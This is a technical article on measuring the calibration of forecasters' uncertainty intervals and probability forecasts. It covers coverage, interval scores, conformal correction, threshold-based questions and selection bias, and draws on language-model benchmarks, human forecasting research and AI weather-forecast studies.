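The intervals are half as wide as they should be in every row. The coverage gap in percentage points is largest at a nominal level of about 83%, but the ratio of actual to expected misses keeps growing as the level rises. An evaluator could make the error in the 99% intervals sound mild by reporting that coverage is 19 points short, or alarming by reporting twenty times as many misses as expected.

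The factor by which the intervals would have to widen is a steadier summary. If the coverage is *C*, it is

$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{\Phi^{-1}\bigl((1+p)/2\bigr)}{\Phi^{-1}\bigl((1+C)/2\bigr)},$$

which is 2 in every row. It allows a rough comparison between studies that used different levels, provided the errors are close to a bell curve and don't lean one way.

Some real systems have much larger calibration errors at some interval levels than at others. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a time-series forecasting model that produces five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. Its software package accepts requests for any other level, but beyond the outer quantiles it repeats their values. On a large benchmark, 10.9% of outcomes fell at or below the requested 1% quantile and 89.3% at or below the requested 99% quantile. The nominal 98% interval therefore covered about 78% of outcomes, as did the nominal 80% interval,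 which has the same ends. The system would look almost perfectly calibrated if tested at 80%, but 20 points overconfident if tested at 98%. Adding exponential tails beyond the outer quantiles brought the extreme quantiles close to their nominal levels without retraining.

A single coverage figure can also average over very different cases. The nominal 80% intervals of another time-series model, *TinyCast* (2026), covered 68% of outcomes overall. Coverage was 83% at short horizons, where the intervals were slightly too wide (underconfident), but only 60% at long horizons, where they were badly overconfident.

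### Coverage without knowledge, and the interval score

A forecaster can hit any coverage target without knowing anything. For example, its 90% intervals will have 90% coverage if it answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" on nine questions out of ten and gives a single arbitrary number on the tenth, but none of those intervals is useful.

The *interval score*, also called the Winkler score, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* at nominal level 1 − *α*, and a true value *y*, it is

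$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

Lower scores are better. The score always includes the width *u* − *l*. The middle term adds a penalty only when the true value falls below the interval, and the last term only when it falls above. Both penalties are proportional to the distance from the interval. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so every unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The table shows the scores of three invented 90% intervals for the silver deficit, whose true value was 117.6 million ounces. The last column applies the same formula to the natural logarithms of the bounds and the true value.

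| Interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 to 135 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 0.50 |
| 95 to 112 | 17 | 20 × 5.6 = 112 | 129 | 1.14 |
| 30 to 125 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 1.43 |

The factor 2/*α* makes the score proper. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the score, and it subtracts 2/*α* whenever the truth lies above the bound. The expected changes cancel when the probability of the truth lying above the bound is *α*/2. The same argument works for the lower bound. For a 90% interval, a forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles of its belief.

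These quantiles are the best answer whether the evaluator scores in ounces or in logarithms of ounces. That is an advantage over point forecasts, where the best answer depended on the unit of error. Taking logarithms can still change which of two imperfect intervals scores better, as the lower two rows show.

Asking for "a 90% interval" doesn't specify which quantiles to report. For the wide lognormal belief from the section on units, with median *m*, the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from 0.19*m* to 5.2*m*. The shortest interval with the same probability runs from 0.04*m* to 3.6*m*. Both have 90% coverage if the belief is correct, but only the first gets the best expected interval score. An evaluator who plans to use this score should ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

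### Coverage on a thousand news questions

QuantSightBench is the main test of language models' intervals for future quantities. Qin and Andriushchenko used news articles to generate questions whose outcomes fell between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025. In the main experiment, a model could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The last column of the table below shows what the widening formula gives for some of the published results, with errors on the log scale.

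| Model | Coverage at a nominal 90% | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 times |

With *N* independent questions, the standard error of a coverage *C* is

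$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{N}},$$

or about 1.3 percentage points for the best model. Its shortfall of 10.9 points is more than eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The order of the leading models is much less certain. The 2.7 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 are about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. All models answered the same questions, so a comparison question by question would be more precise. On the other hand, many questions probably depend on the same events, which makes the effective sample smaller than it looks.

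Coverage and the log interval score rank some models differently. GPT-5.4 has slightly higher coverage than Opus 4.6, but Opus has the better log interval score (7.00 versus 7.32). Qin and Andriushchenko also point to GPT-5.1, which has slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score, and to Sonnet 4.5, whose intervals are wide but still often miss the true value.

A score of 7.32 is surprisingly poor. A forecaster whose intervals always contained the truth would get the same score if each upper bound were about 1,500 times the lower one. Rare but enormous misses are a likely reason, because an interval that is too low by a factor of 1,000 adds a penalty of 20 × ln 1,000, or 138. A model that confused thousands with millions on one question in twenty would add about 7 to its average. If such misses happen that often, the widening factors in the table are too small, because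 modest widening would not bring the true values inside those intervals.

The breakdown by size fits this. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes. Above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several less than 50%. The log interval score exceeded 10 for most models on the largest quantities and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models have trouble with scale. Part of the decline may come from grouping questions by their outcomes. A quantity that turns out unexpectedly high is more likely to land in the top group, so even a calibrated forecaster would miss more often there. This effect is probably small because the groups are so broad, but grouping questions by the model's median forecast would avoid it.

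Qin and Andriushchenko also report that every model gave wider intervals when its estimate was further off, and take this as a sign that the models have some sense of their own uncertainty. However, they measured error from the midpoint of the interval, which itself creates part of this relationship. If the truth is 100, the intervals 50 to 200 and 10 to 1,000 are both centred on the truth on a log scale. Their midpoints are 125 and 505, so the narrow interval appears to be off by 25% and the wide one by 405%. It would be fairer to measure error from the medians that the models supplied.

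### Intervals with no stated level

In another test, Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% from the prompt and let the models decide what an interval meant.

| Model | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named | Log interval score, no level named | Log interval score, 90% named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.44 | 7.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.71 | 7.00 |

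Naming the level raised coverage by about 7 points in both models, with a standard error of about 2, so the models do respond to the number. But 68% coverage without a named level doesn't show overconfidence, because there is no stated probability to compare it with. Asked about Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" unprompted. If a plausible range means something like 70%, 68% is close to calibrated. The same ambiguity arises when a prompt asks how likely an answer is to be "correct" and names no tolerance band. The interval score doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because with *α* set to 0.1 it penalizes a forecaster who meant a 70% interval and got it right.

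Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at requested coverage levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but not wide enough, so their coverage fell further below the requested level. Yet the log interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 improved at higher levels. Between 90% and 95%, the penalty per unit of distance doubles from 20 to 40, so with wider intervals the score can improve only if the average distance of the misses falls by more than half. The two models therefore came closer to the truth when they missed. Whether their 95% intervals are better than their 90% intervals depends on whether a user cares more about the size of the misses or about getting the requested coverage.

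### Zeros on a logarithmic scale

On a log scale, an interval with a lower bound of zero is infinitely wide. For a question about the number of deaths in a storm, zero may be both a sensible lower bound and the correct answer. Qin and Andriushchenko give no rule for such cases.

The paper seems to have scored only about 918 of its 1,000 questions. With all 1,000, every coverage would be a multiple of 0.1%, so a figure such as 65.36% must come from a different total. Of the fifteen coverages given to two decimals, eight fit a total of exactly 918 (65.36% is 600 out of 918), and the other seven fit totals between 913 and 917. The missing questions may include those with zero or negative answers, though failed responses or other filters could also account for them.

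An evaluator who keeps the zeros has to replace them with a small number, and the choice of number affects the score. If the interval is 0 to 3 and the truth is 1, replacing zero with 0.01 gives a log interval score of 5.7, and replacing it with 0.0001 gives 10.3. Adding 1 to every value before taking logarithms keeps the score finite but makes it depend on whether the answer is in units or in millions. The unlogged interval score handles zeros without any replacement, and an evaluator could use it for these questions after dividing by a typical size for each.

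### Newer models

Results on newer models are scarcer, and most don't report coverage for forecasts. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max on daily news questions and scored the numerical ones with a relative weighted interval score, which combines intervals at several levels. Their own forecasting agent had the best (lowest) score with both models, and they conclude that its intervals are tighter. The score alone doesn't show this, because wider intervals that miss less often can also lower it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score ranged from 0.865 to 4.152 depending on the software around the model, so a score for the model alone would mean little.

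The broadest recent evidence on coverage comes from data analysis. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve models invented datasets, for which the researchers knew the true values, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the average effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval for each. Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals contained the true value. GPT-6 Astra reached 46%. Coverage was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when the researchers had replaced important variables with very noisy measurements.

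The agents mostly calculated these intervals with standard statistical formulas, so the intervals differ from a forecaster's judgment. Such formulas usually capture how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next, but not the error from a poor measurement or a wrong model. Agents whose intervals contained the true value used much the same formulas as agents whose intervals missed it, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the misses.

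Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as "centered too narrow", meaning that the estimate was acceptable but the interval was too narrow. The median interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide. But "acceptable" is defined by a generous tolerance band, which allows an error of up to 0.25 after division by 1 plus the size of the true effect. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate is about a seventh of the true effect, yet its normalized error is only 0.09, so it counts as acceptable. For small effects, the added 1 turns a relative band into an absolute one that is wider than the effect. A stricter band would move some of the 72% into the group with wrong estimates, and the advice to a developer would change from widening the intervals to improving the estimates.

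Models also do badly on facts about the present. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Their nominal 95% intervals covered 9% to 44% of the true values. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 9.5%, or widening factors of about 3.5 and 16. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not consistently improve coverage. On QuantSightBench, by contrast, high reasoning effort raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%. That benchmark's forecasting questions came with background information, which may have given the model more to reason about.

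Refusals complicate such comparisons. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions, and Hobor and colleagues found that the questions it did answer tended to be easier. Measuring coverage only on answered questions therefore rewards a system for skipping hard ones. *OpenEstimate*, a similar benchmark by Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), found only a weak relationship between models' accuracy and their confidence.

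### Intervals that ignore the level

Some older models gave nearly the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt named. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both long outdated, at five confidence levels on thousands of exam and finance questions with numerical answers. *Overprecision* is psychologists' term for too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. It differs from overestimating one's ability and from believing oneself better than others. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage.

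| Questions and prompt | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam, step-by-step reasoning | 81.2% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
| General exam, direct answer | 68.9% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| Medical exam, direct answer | 60.4% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Finance, direct answer | 17.0% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 21.1% |

With step-by-step reasoning on the general exam, the model is 21 points underconfident at a nominal 60%, almost perfectly calibrated at 80% and 15 points overconfident at 95%. A study that used just one of these levels could have reported underconfidence, near-perfect calibration or overconfidence, depending on the level it chose.

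Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the nominal level and the length of the interval, and suggest that the models either don't understand confidence or can't adjust it on instruction. The correlation is weak evidence for this. The answers range up to nearly ten trillion, so interval lengths could vary enough between questions to hide the effect even if a higher nominal level doubled every interval. The flat coverage is stronger evidence, but it has another possible explanation. Many exam questions have an exact answer that a model either works out or gets badly wrong. If GPT-4o-mini solved 80% of the questions and was far off on the rest, moderately widening its intervals would barely change their coverage.

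### FermiEval and its hidden band

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar plateau at higher confidence levels. Its benchmark, FermiEval, uses 1,000 questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with 500 for testing and 500 for fitting corrections. The main models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and are now old. On average, their nominal 99% intervals covered about 65% of the true answers. GPT-4o-mini covered 63% at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. A forecaster who halved the true spread would have covered 59% at a nominal 90% and 80% at 99%, so a constant underestimate of the spread doesn't explain the plateau.

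FermiEval records every true answer as a whole power of ten, and models must give their bounds the same way. The answer for the pennies is 10¹³. If the author rounded to the nearest power, that could mean anything from about 3.2 trillion to 32 trillion. An interval from 10¹³ to 10¹³ has no width, but it counts as covering every true value in that tenfold range. Each interval therefore has a hidden tolerance band of half a power of ten, a factor of 3.16, at each end.

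Rounding can raise coverage substantially. Suppose the true exponent follows a bell curve around the forecast with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of one power of ten on either side covers 68% of exact values but 87% of rounded ones. An interval of zero width covers 0% of exact values and 38% of rounded ones. FermiEval's 65% coverage is therefore higher than the models would get on a test that used exact answers.

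Rounding an interval's endpoints can also affect coverage. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied intervals for ratings on whole-number scales. Shrinking an interval from 2.2–3.9 to 3, the only rating inside it, leaves coverage unchanged. Expanding it to 2–4 can raise coverage because the interval then also contains the ratings 2 and 4. Anyone evaluating intervals for rounded quantities should therefore report whether the endpoints were rounded inward or outward.

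### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

To explain the plateau, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model sees only part of its own belief at a time. The full belief is a distribution *F*. Each time the model answers, it perceives a random slice of *F* that contains a share *β* of the probability, and treats the slice as if it were everything. An interval at nominal level 1 − *α* then contains 1 − *α* of the slice, so its probability under *F* is only

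$$\beta(1-\alpha).$$

If *F* is accurate, this is also the coverage. With *β* = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% at a nominal 90%, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%. It can never exceed 65%, which roughly matches FermiEval's results.

The hypothesis fits the data less well at lower levels, where it predicts that coverage at a nominal 60% should be only 60/95 of the coverage at 95%. On the general exam with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's 79.6% coverage at 95% would imply about 50% at a nominal 60%, but Bahaj and colleagues measured 81.2%. The questions differ between the two studies, but coverage for the same model shows no sign of the predicted drop. A simpler explanation for both plateaus would be that the model ignores the requested level.

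The hypothesis suggests a remedy. If each answer comes from a different random slice, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that these converge to the 5% and 95% quantiles of *F*, whatever the size of the slice. This recovers only the model's belief, so the intervals will still miss if that belief is wrong. The proof also requires the slices to vary as described. When Bahaj and colleagues combined three of GPT-4o-mini's intervals into one spanning all three, coverage rose from about 60% to 71% on the medical questions. This shows that repeated answers vary, but it is a weak test of the hypothesis because widening an interval can never reduce its coverage.

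### Conformal adjustment

A more dependable correction uses past errors and makes no assumption about how the model reasons. *Split conformal prediction*, as Epstein and colleagues apply it, works as follows. The evaluator sets aside *n* questions with known answers and calculates, for each interval, how far the truth lies outside it:

$$s_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\ y_i-u_i).$$

The result is negative when the truth is inside the interval. The evaluator sorts these results, takes the one at position *k* = ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and extends every new interval by that amount at both ends.

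Suppose nine 80% intervals on the power-of-ten scale give the values −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth value is 2, so a new interval from 10³ to 10⁵ widens by two powers of ten at each end and becomes 10¹ to 10⁷. If the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the adjusted interval has at least an 80% chance of containing the truth.

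In FermiEval, this adjustment brought coverage close to nominal for all the main models. At a nominal 99%, it also cut the average interval score, where lower is better, by 59%, from 293 to 119. At 95%, GPT-4o-mini scored 55.6 and a small Grok model 59.3 before the adjustment, but afterwards they were nearly equal, at 42.7 and 42.6. Part of GPT-4o-mini's lead evidently came from better-sized intervals rather than better information.

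Adding the same amount to every interval suits FermiEval, where all answers are exponents, but would fail on a mixture of percentages and salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore divide each error by the width of the model's interval and multiply new widths by the resulting factor. If the model gives wider intervals for questions that are harder for it, this also preserves the relative widths.

The guarantee has limits that a table of corrected coverages can hide:

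- It holds on average over all questions. Coverage can still be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones, as it was for TinyCast's short and long horizons.
- Each nominal level needs its own correction, and high levels need many known answers. At 95%, the position *k* exceeds *n* unless *n* is at least 19, so a smaller set can't support any finite interval. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups with fewer than 15.
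- Forecasting questions change with the news, which can break exchangeability. A correction fitted in a calm year will be too small in a crisis.

After conformal adjustment, evaluators also can no longer use coverage to compare systems. Even a model that guesses at random will reach about 95% coverage once the evaluator has widened its intervals enough, so any remaining difference between systems must appear in the width or the interval score.

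### Human forecasters and the form of the question

Psychologists have long known that people's 90% intervals contain the truth far less than 90% of the time. They have also found that the same belief looks well or badly calibrated depending on the form of the answer, an effect called *format dependence*. Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, cite a 1999 study by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson as part of the evidence that people's probability judgments can be fairly realistic while the intervals they produce are extremely overconfident.

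Small changes in how people are asked for an interval can affect its coverage. An 80% interval should have the same ends as two separate bounds, one that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding and one that it has a 90% chance of falling below. *The Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy* (2020) reports that people in Soll and Klayman's 2004 experiments were more overconfident when they gave a single interval than when they gave the two bounds separately. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern reports coverage of 39% for the single interval and 57% for the two bounds in an experiment of this kind. Soll and Klayman attribute some of the overconfidence to random variation in how wide people make their intervals, but most of it to intervals that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% of the necessary width.

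In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in two experiments that people were overconfident when they produced intervals for a given probability, but that the overconfidence almost disappeared when they estimated the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, participants in a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen produced intervals at a confidence level such as 90% and later judged that their own intervals would contain the truth only about 50% of the time.

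Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference to *naïve sampling*, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Someone who recalls four comparable cities and reports the range from the smallest to the largest will, on average, capture only 60% of all such cities, since the expected share for *n* random cases is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). But when people are given an interval, the share of recalled cities that fall inside it matches, on average, the share of all such cities that do. A small sample therefore makes the intervals people produce too narrow without biasing their judgments of intervals they are given.

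Formats that have people judge intervals seem to help. In Haran's dissertation, respondents assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to intervals covering the whole range of possible values. Intervals calculated from these probabilities had significantly higher coverage than directly stated 90% intervals, though greater width could explain the difference. In a procedure quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, experts first set realistic limits and then rated their confidence in them. Coverage was 68.1% for 80% intervals, which the quoted researchers call a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

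No published study appears to have made Winman, Hansson and Juslin's comparison with language models. The closest evidence comes from FermiEval, where Epstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals with intervals they built from its token probabilities. At a nominal 90%, coverage rose from 63% to 85%, but the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. Because the intervals themselves changed, the result doesn't show how the model would judge its original ones. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that, in situations where a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty in 14% of cases when answering in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when giving a numerical rating. Format clearly matters for that model, but none of the formats tested was an interval.

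The intervals in QuantSightBench could be used to test whether a model is as overconfident when judging intervals as when producing them. A researcher could take GPT-5.4's 90% intervals, remove the stated confidence level, and ask the model in a new conversation how likely each one is to contain the true value. About 75% of the intervals do, so the model is about 15 points overconfident when producing them. If its answers averaged 90%, it would be just as overconfident when judging them. If they averaged 76%, it would be overconfident by only about 1 point on average.

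## Yes-or-no questions made by cutting a quantity at a threshold

A question such as "Will the 2025 silver deficit exceed 100 million ounces?" needs no tolerance band or interval, but someone still had to choose the threshold of 100 million. A different threshold would have changed both the difficulty of the question and the measured calibration.

### Where the cut-offs come from

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generates many of its questions from databases, using templates that set the threshold at the current value or a fixed percentage above it. Forecasters predict, for example, whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville in northern France will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecast is due, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and whether a certain chess player's rating will be at least 1% higher. Chess ratings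 only express differences between players, so 1% of a rating is as arbitrary as 1% of a temperature in Celsius. Forecasters answer each question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

Databases supplied 4,375 of the 6,435 questions (68%) in ForecastBench's question bank in 2024. Each round aims for equal numbers from nine sources, five of which are databases, so their share of a round is about 56%. Both figures only approximate the share of questions that cut a quantity at a threshold, because some questions from prediction markets do so too, such as whether the Cavendish will fall below 50% of world banana exports.

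In Metaculus's spring 2026 AI tournament, 56% of questions had yes-or-no answers, so at most that share were yes-or-no questions made by cutting a quantity at a threshold. Some had no obvious quantity behind them, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1. The question of whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15 is less clear, since it cuts the filing date, and a later deadline would have made Yes more likely. Some multiple-choice questions cut a quantity at several thresholds. One split the global temperature ranking for March 2026 into warmest on record, second or third, fourth to tenth, and lower. Metaculus reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so always giving Yes a 33% probability would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.22.

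### The same knowledge at different cut-offs

A calibrated forecaster that assigns probability *p* to an event has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). Its expected score is therefore 0.25 if the threshold is at the median of its forecast for the quantity and 0.09 if the threshold is at the 90th percentile, even though the forecast is the same in both cases.

The Abbeville question shows that one template can produce both easy and hard questions. The forecasts were due on July 21, 2024, and the later dates included January 17 and July 21, 2025. A January day in northern France is almost never warmer than a July day, so anyone who knows the seasons can answer close to 0% for the January date and expect a score near zero. For the July date, the question is close to a coin toss unless July 21, 2024 was unusually hot or cool.

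Extreme cut-offs also hide differences in knowledge between forecasters. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve and two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated. One knows only the quantity's long-run distribution, while the other has information that accounts for a third of the variance.

| Cut-off, as a percentile of the long-run distribution | Brier score, less informed | Brier score, better informed | Difference |
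|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.054 |
| 90th | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.013 |
| 99th | 0.0099 | 0.0094 | 0.0005 |

With the threshold at the 99th percentile, both forecasters' scores look excellent, and an evaluator would need many more questions to tell them apart. ForecastBench now uses what Epoch AI describes as a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, on which an uninformed guess gets 50%. Such an adjustment can stop a system from looking good just because it answered easy questions, but it can't make those questions more informative.

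Raw Brier scores are an unreliable measure of how hard questions are. In 2024, superforecasters scored 0.118 on ForecastBench's database questions and 0.074 on its market questions. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the market questions were easier, because until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the previous day's crowd forecast. A forecaster who agrees with a crowd at 30% gets a perfect 0 before the question resolves and, if the true probability is 30%, an expected 0.21 afterwards.

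Moving the cut-off changes measured calibration as well. The forecaster from the section on intervals, whose stated spread is half the true one, would get these results:

| Cut-off above the median, in true standard deviations | Stated probability of exceeding it | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
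| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.3 points |

This forecaster looks perfectly calibrated when every cut-off is at the median. When the cut-offs are one standard deviation above the median, it is badly overconfident, and the event happens seven times as often as it predicts. At two standard deviations, the gap between the predicted and actual frequencies shrinks to 2.3 percentage points, but the event happens about 700 times as often as predicted.

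Cut-offs near the median mainly test whether the forecaster's central estimate is too high or too low, and those further out test the spread of the forecast. "Will this share price be higher than today's?" nearly always has a cut-off near the median, since a share is roughly as likely to rise as to fall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on the database questions in May 2026. To the extent that those questions have cut-offs near the median, the result provides little evidence about whether the systems' forecasts have the right spread.

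Mixing high and low cut-offs can hide the error again. When the cut-off is one standard deviation below the median, the same forecaster gives 97.7% to an event that happens 84.1% of the time. If there are equal numbers of high and low cut-offs, the average probability and the average frequency are both 50%. The error still shows up in the ECE because the two kinds of question fall in different bins.

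### Threshold calibration

A full forecast distribution contains an answer for every possible cut-off. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability the forecaster gives to the quantity *Y* being at or below *t*. The forecaster has *threshold calibration* if, for every cut-off *t* and every probability *p*,

$$P\bigl(Y\le t \;\big|\; F(t)=p\bigr)=p.$$

Across all the times an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance that the deficit will be at most 100 million ounces, the deficit should be that low 30% of the time. The same should hold for any other number.

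Quantile calibration instead fixes the probability and lets the value vary from one occasion to the next. A forecaster can have calibrated quantiles at every level and still be badly calibrated at a fixed cut-off. Suppose a quantity is equally likely each day to land anywhere between 0 and 100, and nobody can predict it any better than that. A forecaster's quantiles are too low on odd days, with the *α*-quantile at 100*α*², and too high on even days, with the *α*-quantile at 100(2*α* − *α*²). Its 90% quantile is then 81 on odd days and 99 on even days. The outcome falls at or below that quantile on 81% of odd days and 99% of even days, which averages to 90%. Every other quantile is calibrated for the same reason.

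When asked whether the quantity will exceed 50, this forecaster gives a probability of 29% on odd days and 71% on even days, but the true chance is always 50%. Its quantiles look perfectly calibrated because the evaluator pooled the odd and even days, so the opposite errors cancelled out. Grouping the days by the forecaster's 90% quantile would also have revealed these errors.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a stronger condition, *auto-calibration*, which rules out both kinds of failure. It requires the outcomes to follow the forecast distribution across all the occasions when a forecaster issues that same distribution. Forecasters rarely issue exactly the same distribution twice, so an evaluator can usually check only a few cut-offs or quantiles.

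*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Cutoff Calibration Error", whose cutoffs apply to the forecast probability rather than to the quantity being forecast. For example, a doctor might intervene when the forecast risk is 80% or more. The error is the largest average difference between forecasts and outcomes in any range of probabilities, weighted by how often forecasts fall in that range. Rossellini and colleagues prove that evaluators can estimate it reliably from limited data, which they can't always do with the ECE. But it measures calibration for only one yes-or-no event at a time, so a rainfall forecaster could have a low error for "more than 1 mm" and a high one for "more than 50 mm".

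### The forecaster's dilemma

If evaluators look only at cases where a disaster happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Selecting cases this way seems natural because people care most about extreme outcomes. One of the paper's examples is the praise for economists who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. Another is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the earthquake in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

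Their simulation has the same structure as the example with two calibrated forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knows the part of each outcome that accounts for a third of the variance, and the rest is luck. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicts the long-run average. The "extremist" adds 2.5 (2.5 standard deviations of the outcome) to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
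|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall, but does better on the extreme cases. Extreme outcomes are usually due partly to luck, which nobody could have forecast. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high.

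The bias can arise even when nobody games the evaluation. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecast after running out of strawberries by midday. If the shop checks only on such days, even a calibrated forecast will look too low. The effect is even stronger for yes-or-no questions, because someone who always answers 100% gets a perfect Brier score on the questions that resolved Yes.

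As with QuantSightBench's size groups, an evaluator can avoid the bias by selecting cases based on the *forecast*. On days when a calibrated forecaster predicts an average of 2, the outcomes average 2.

### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*) raises this problem. It compared AI weather models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all cases in 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it is for).

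Zhang and colleagues selected cases by outcome, keeping only those where the observed value at a grid point beat every value for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. An error measure computed only on these cases leaves out every false alarm.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how much depends on this choice. (The lead author of the *Science Advances* paper is a co-author.) They used forecasts for 2022 and counted the false alarms too. Converted to a rate per 100 records that actually occurred, their figures look like this:

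| Type of record | HRES | GraphCast (AI) | Aurora (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 53 caught, 99 false alarms | 30 caught, 30 false alarms | 27 caught, 11 false alarms |
| Cold | 51 caught, 43 false alarms | 30 caught, 18 false alarms | 35 caught, 10 false alarms |
| Wind | 38 caught, 62 false alarms | 9 caught, 19 false alarms | 10 caught, 5 false alarms |

HRES catches more records of every type than Aurora, but it also raises more false alarms. For heat, switching from Aurora to HRES catches 26 more records and raises 88 more false alarms, so the switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. For cold and wind, that ratio is about 2.

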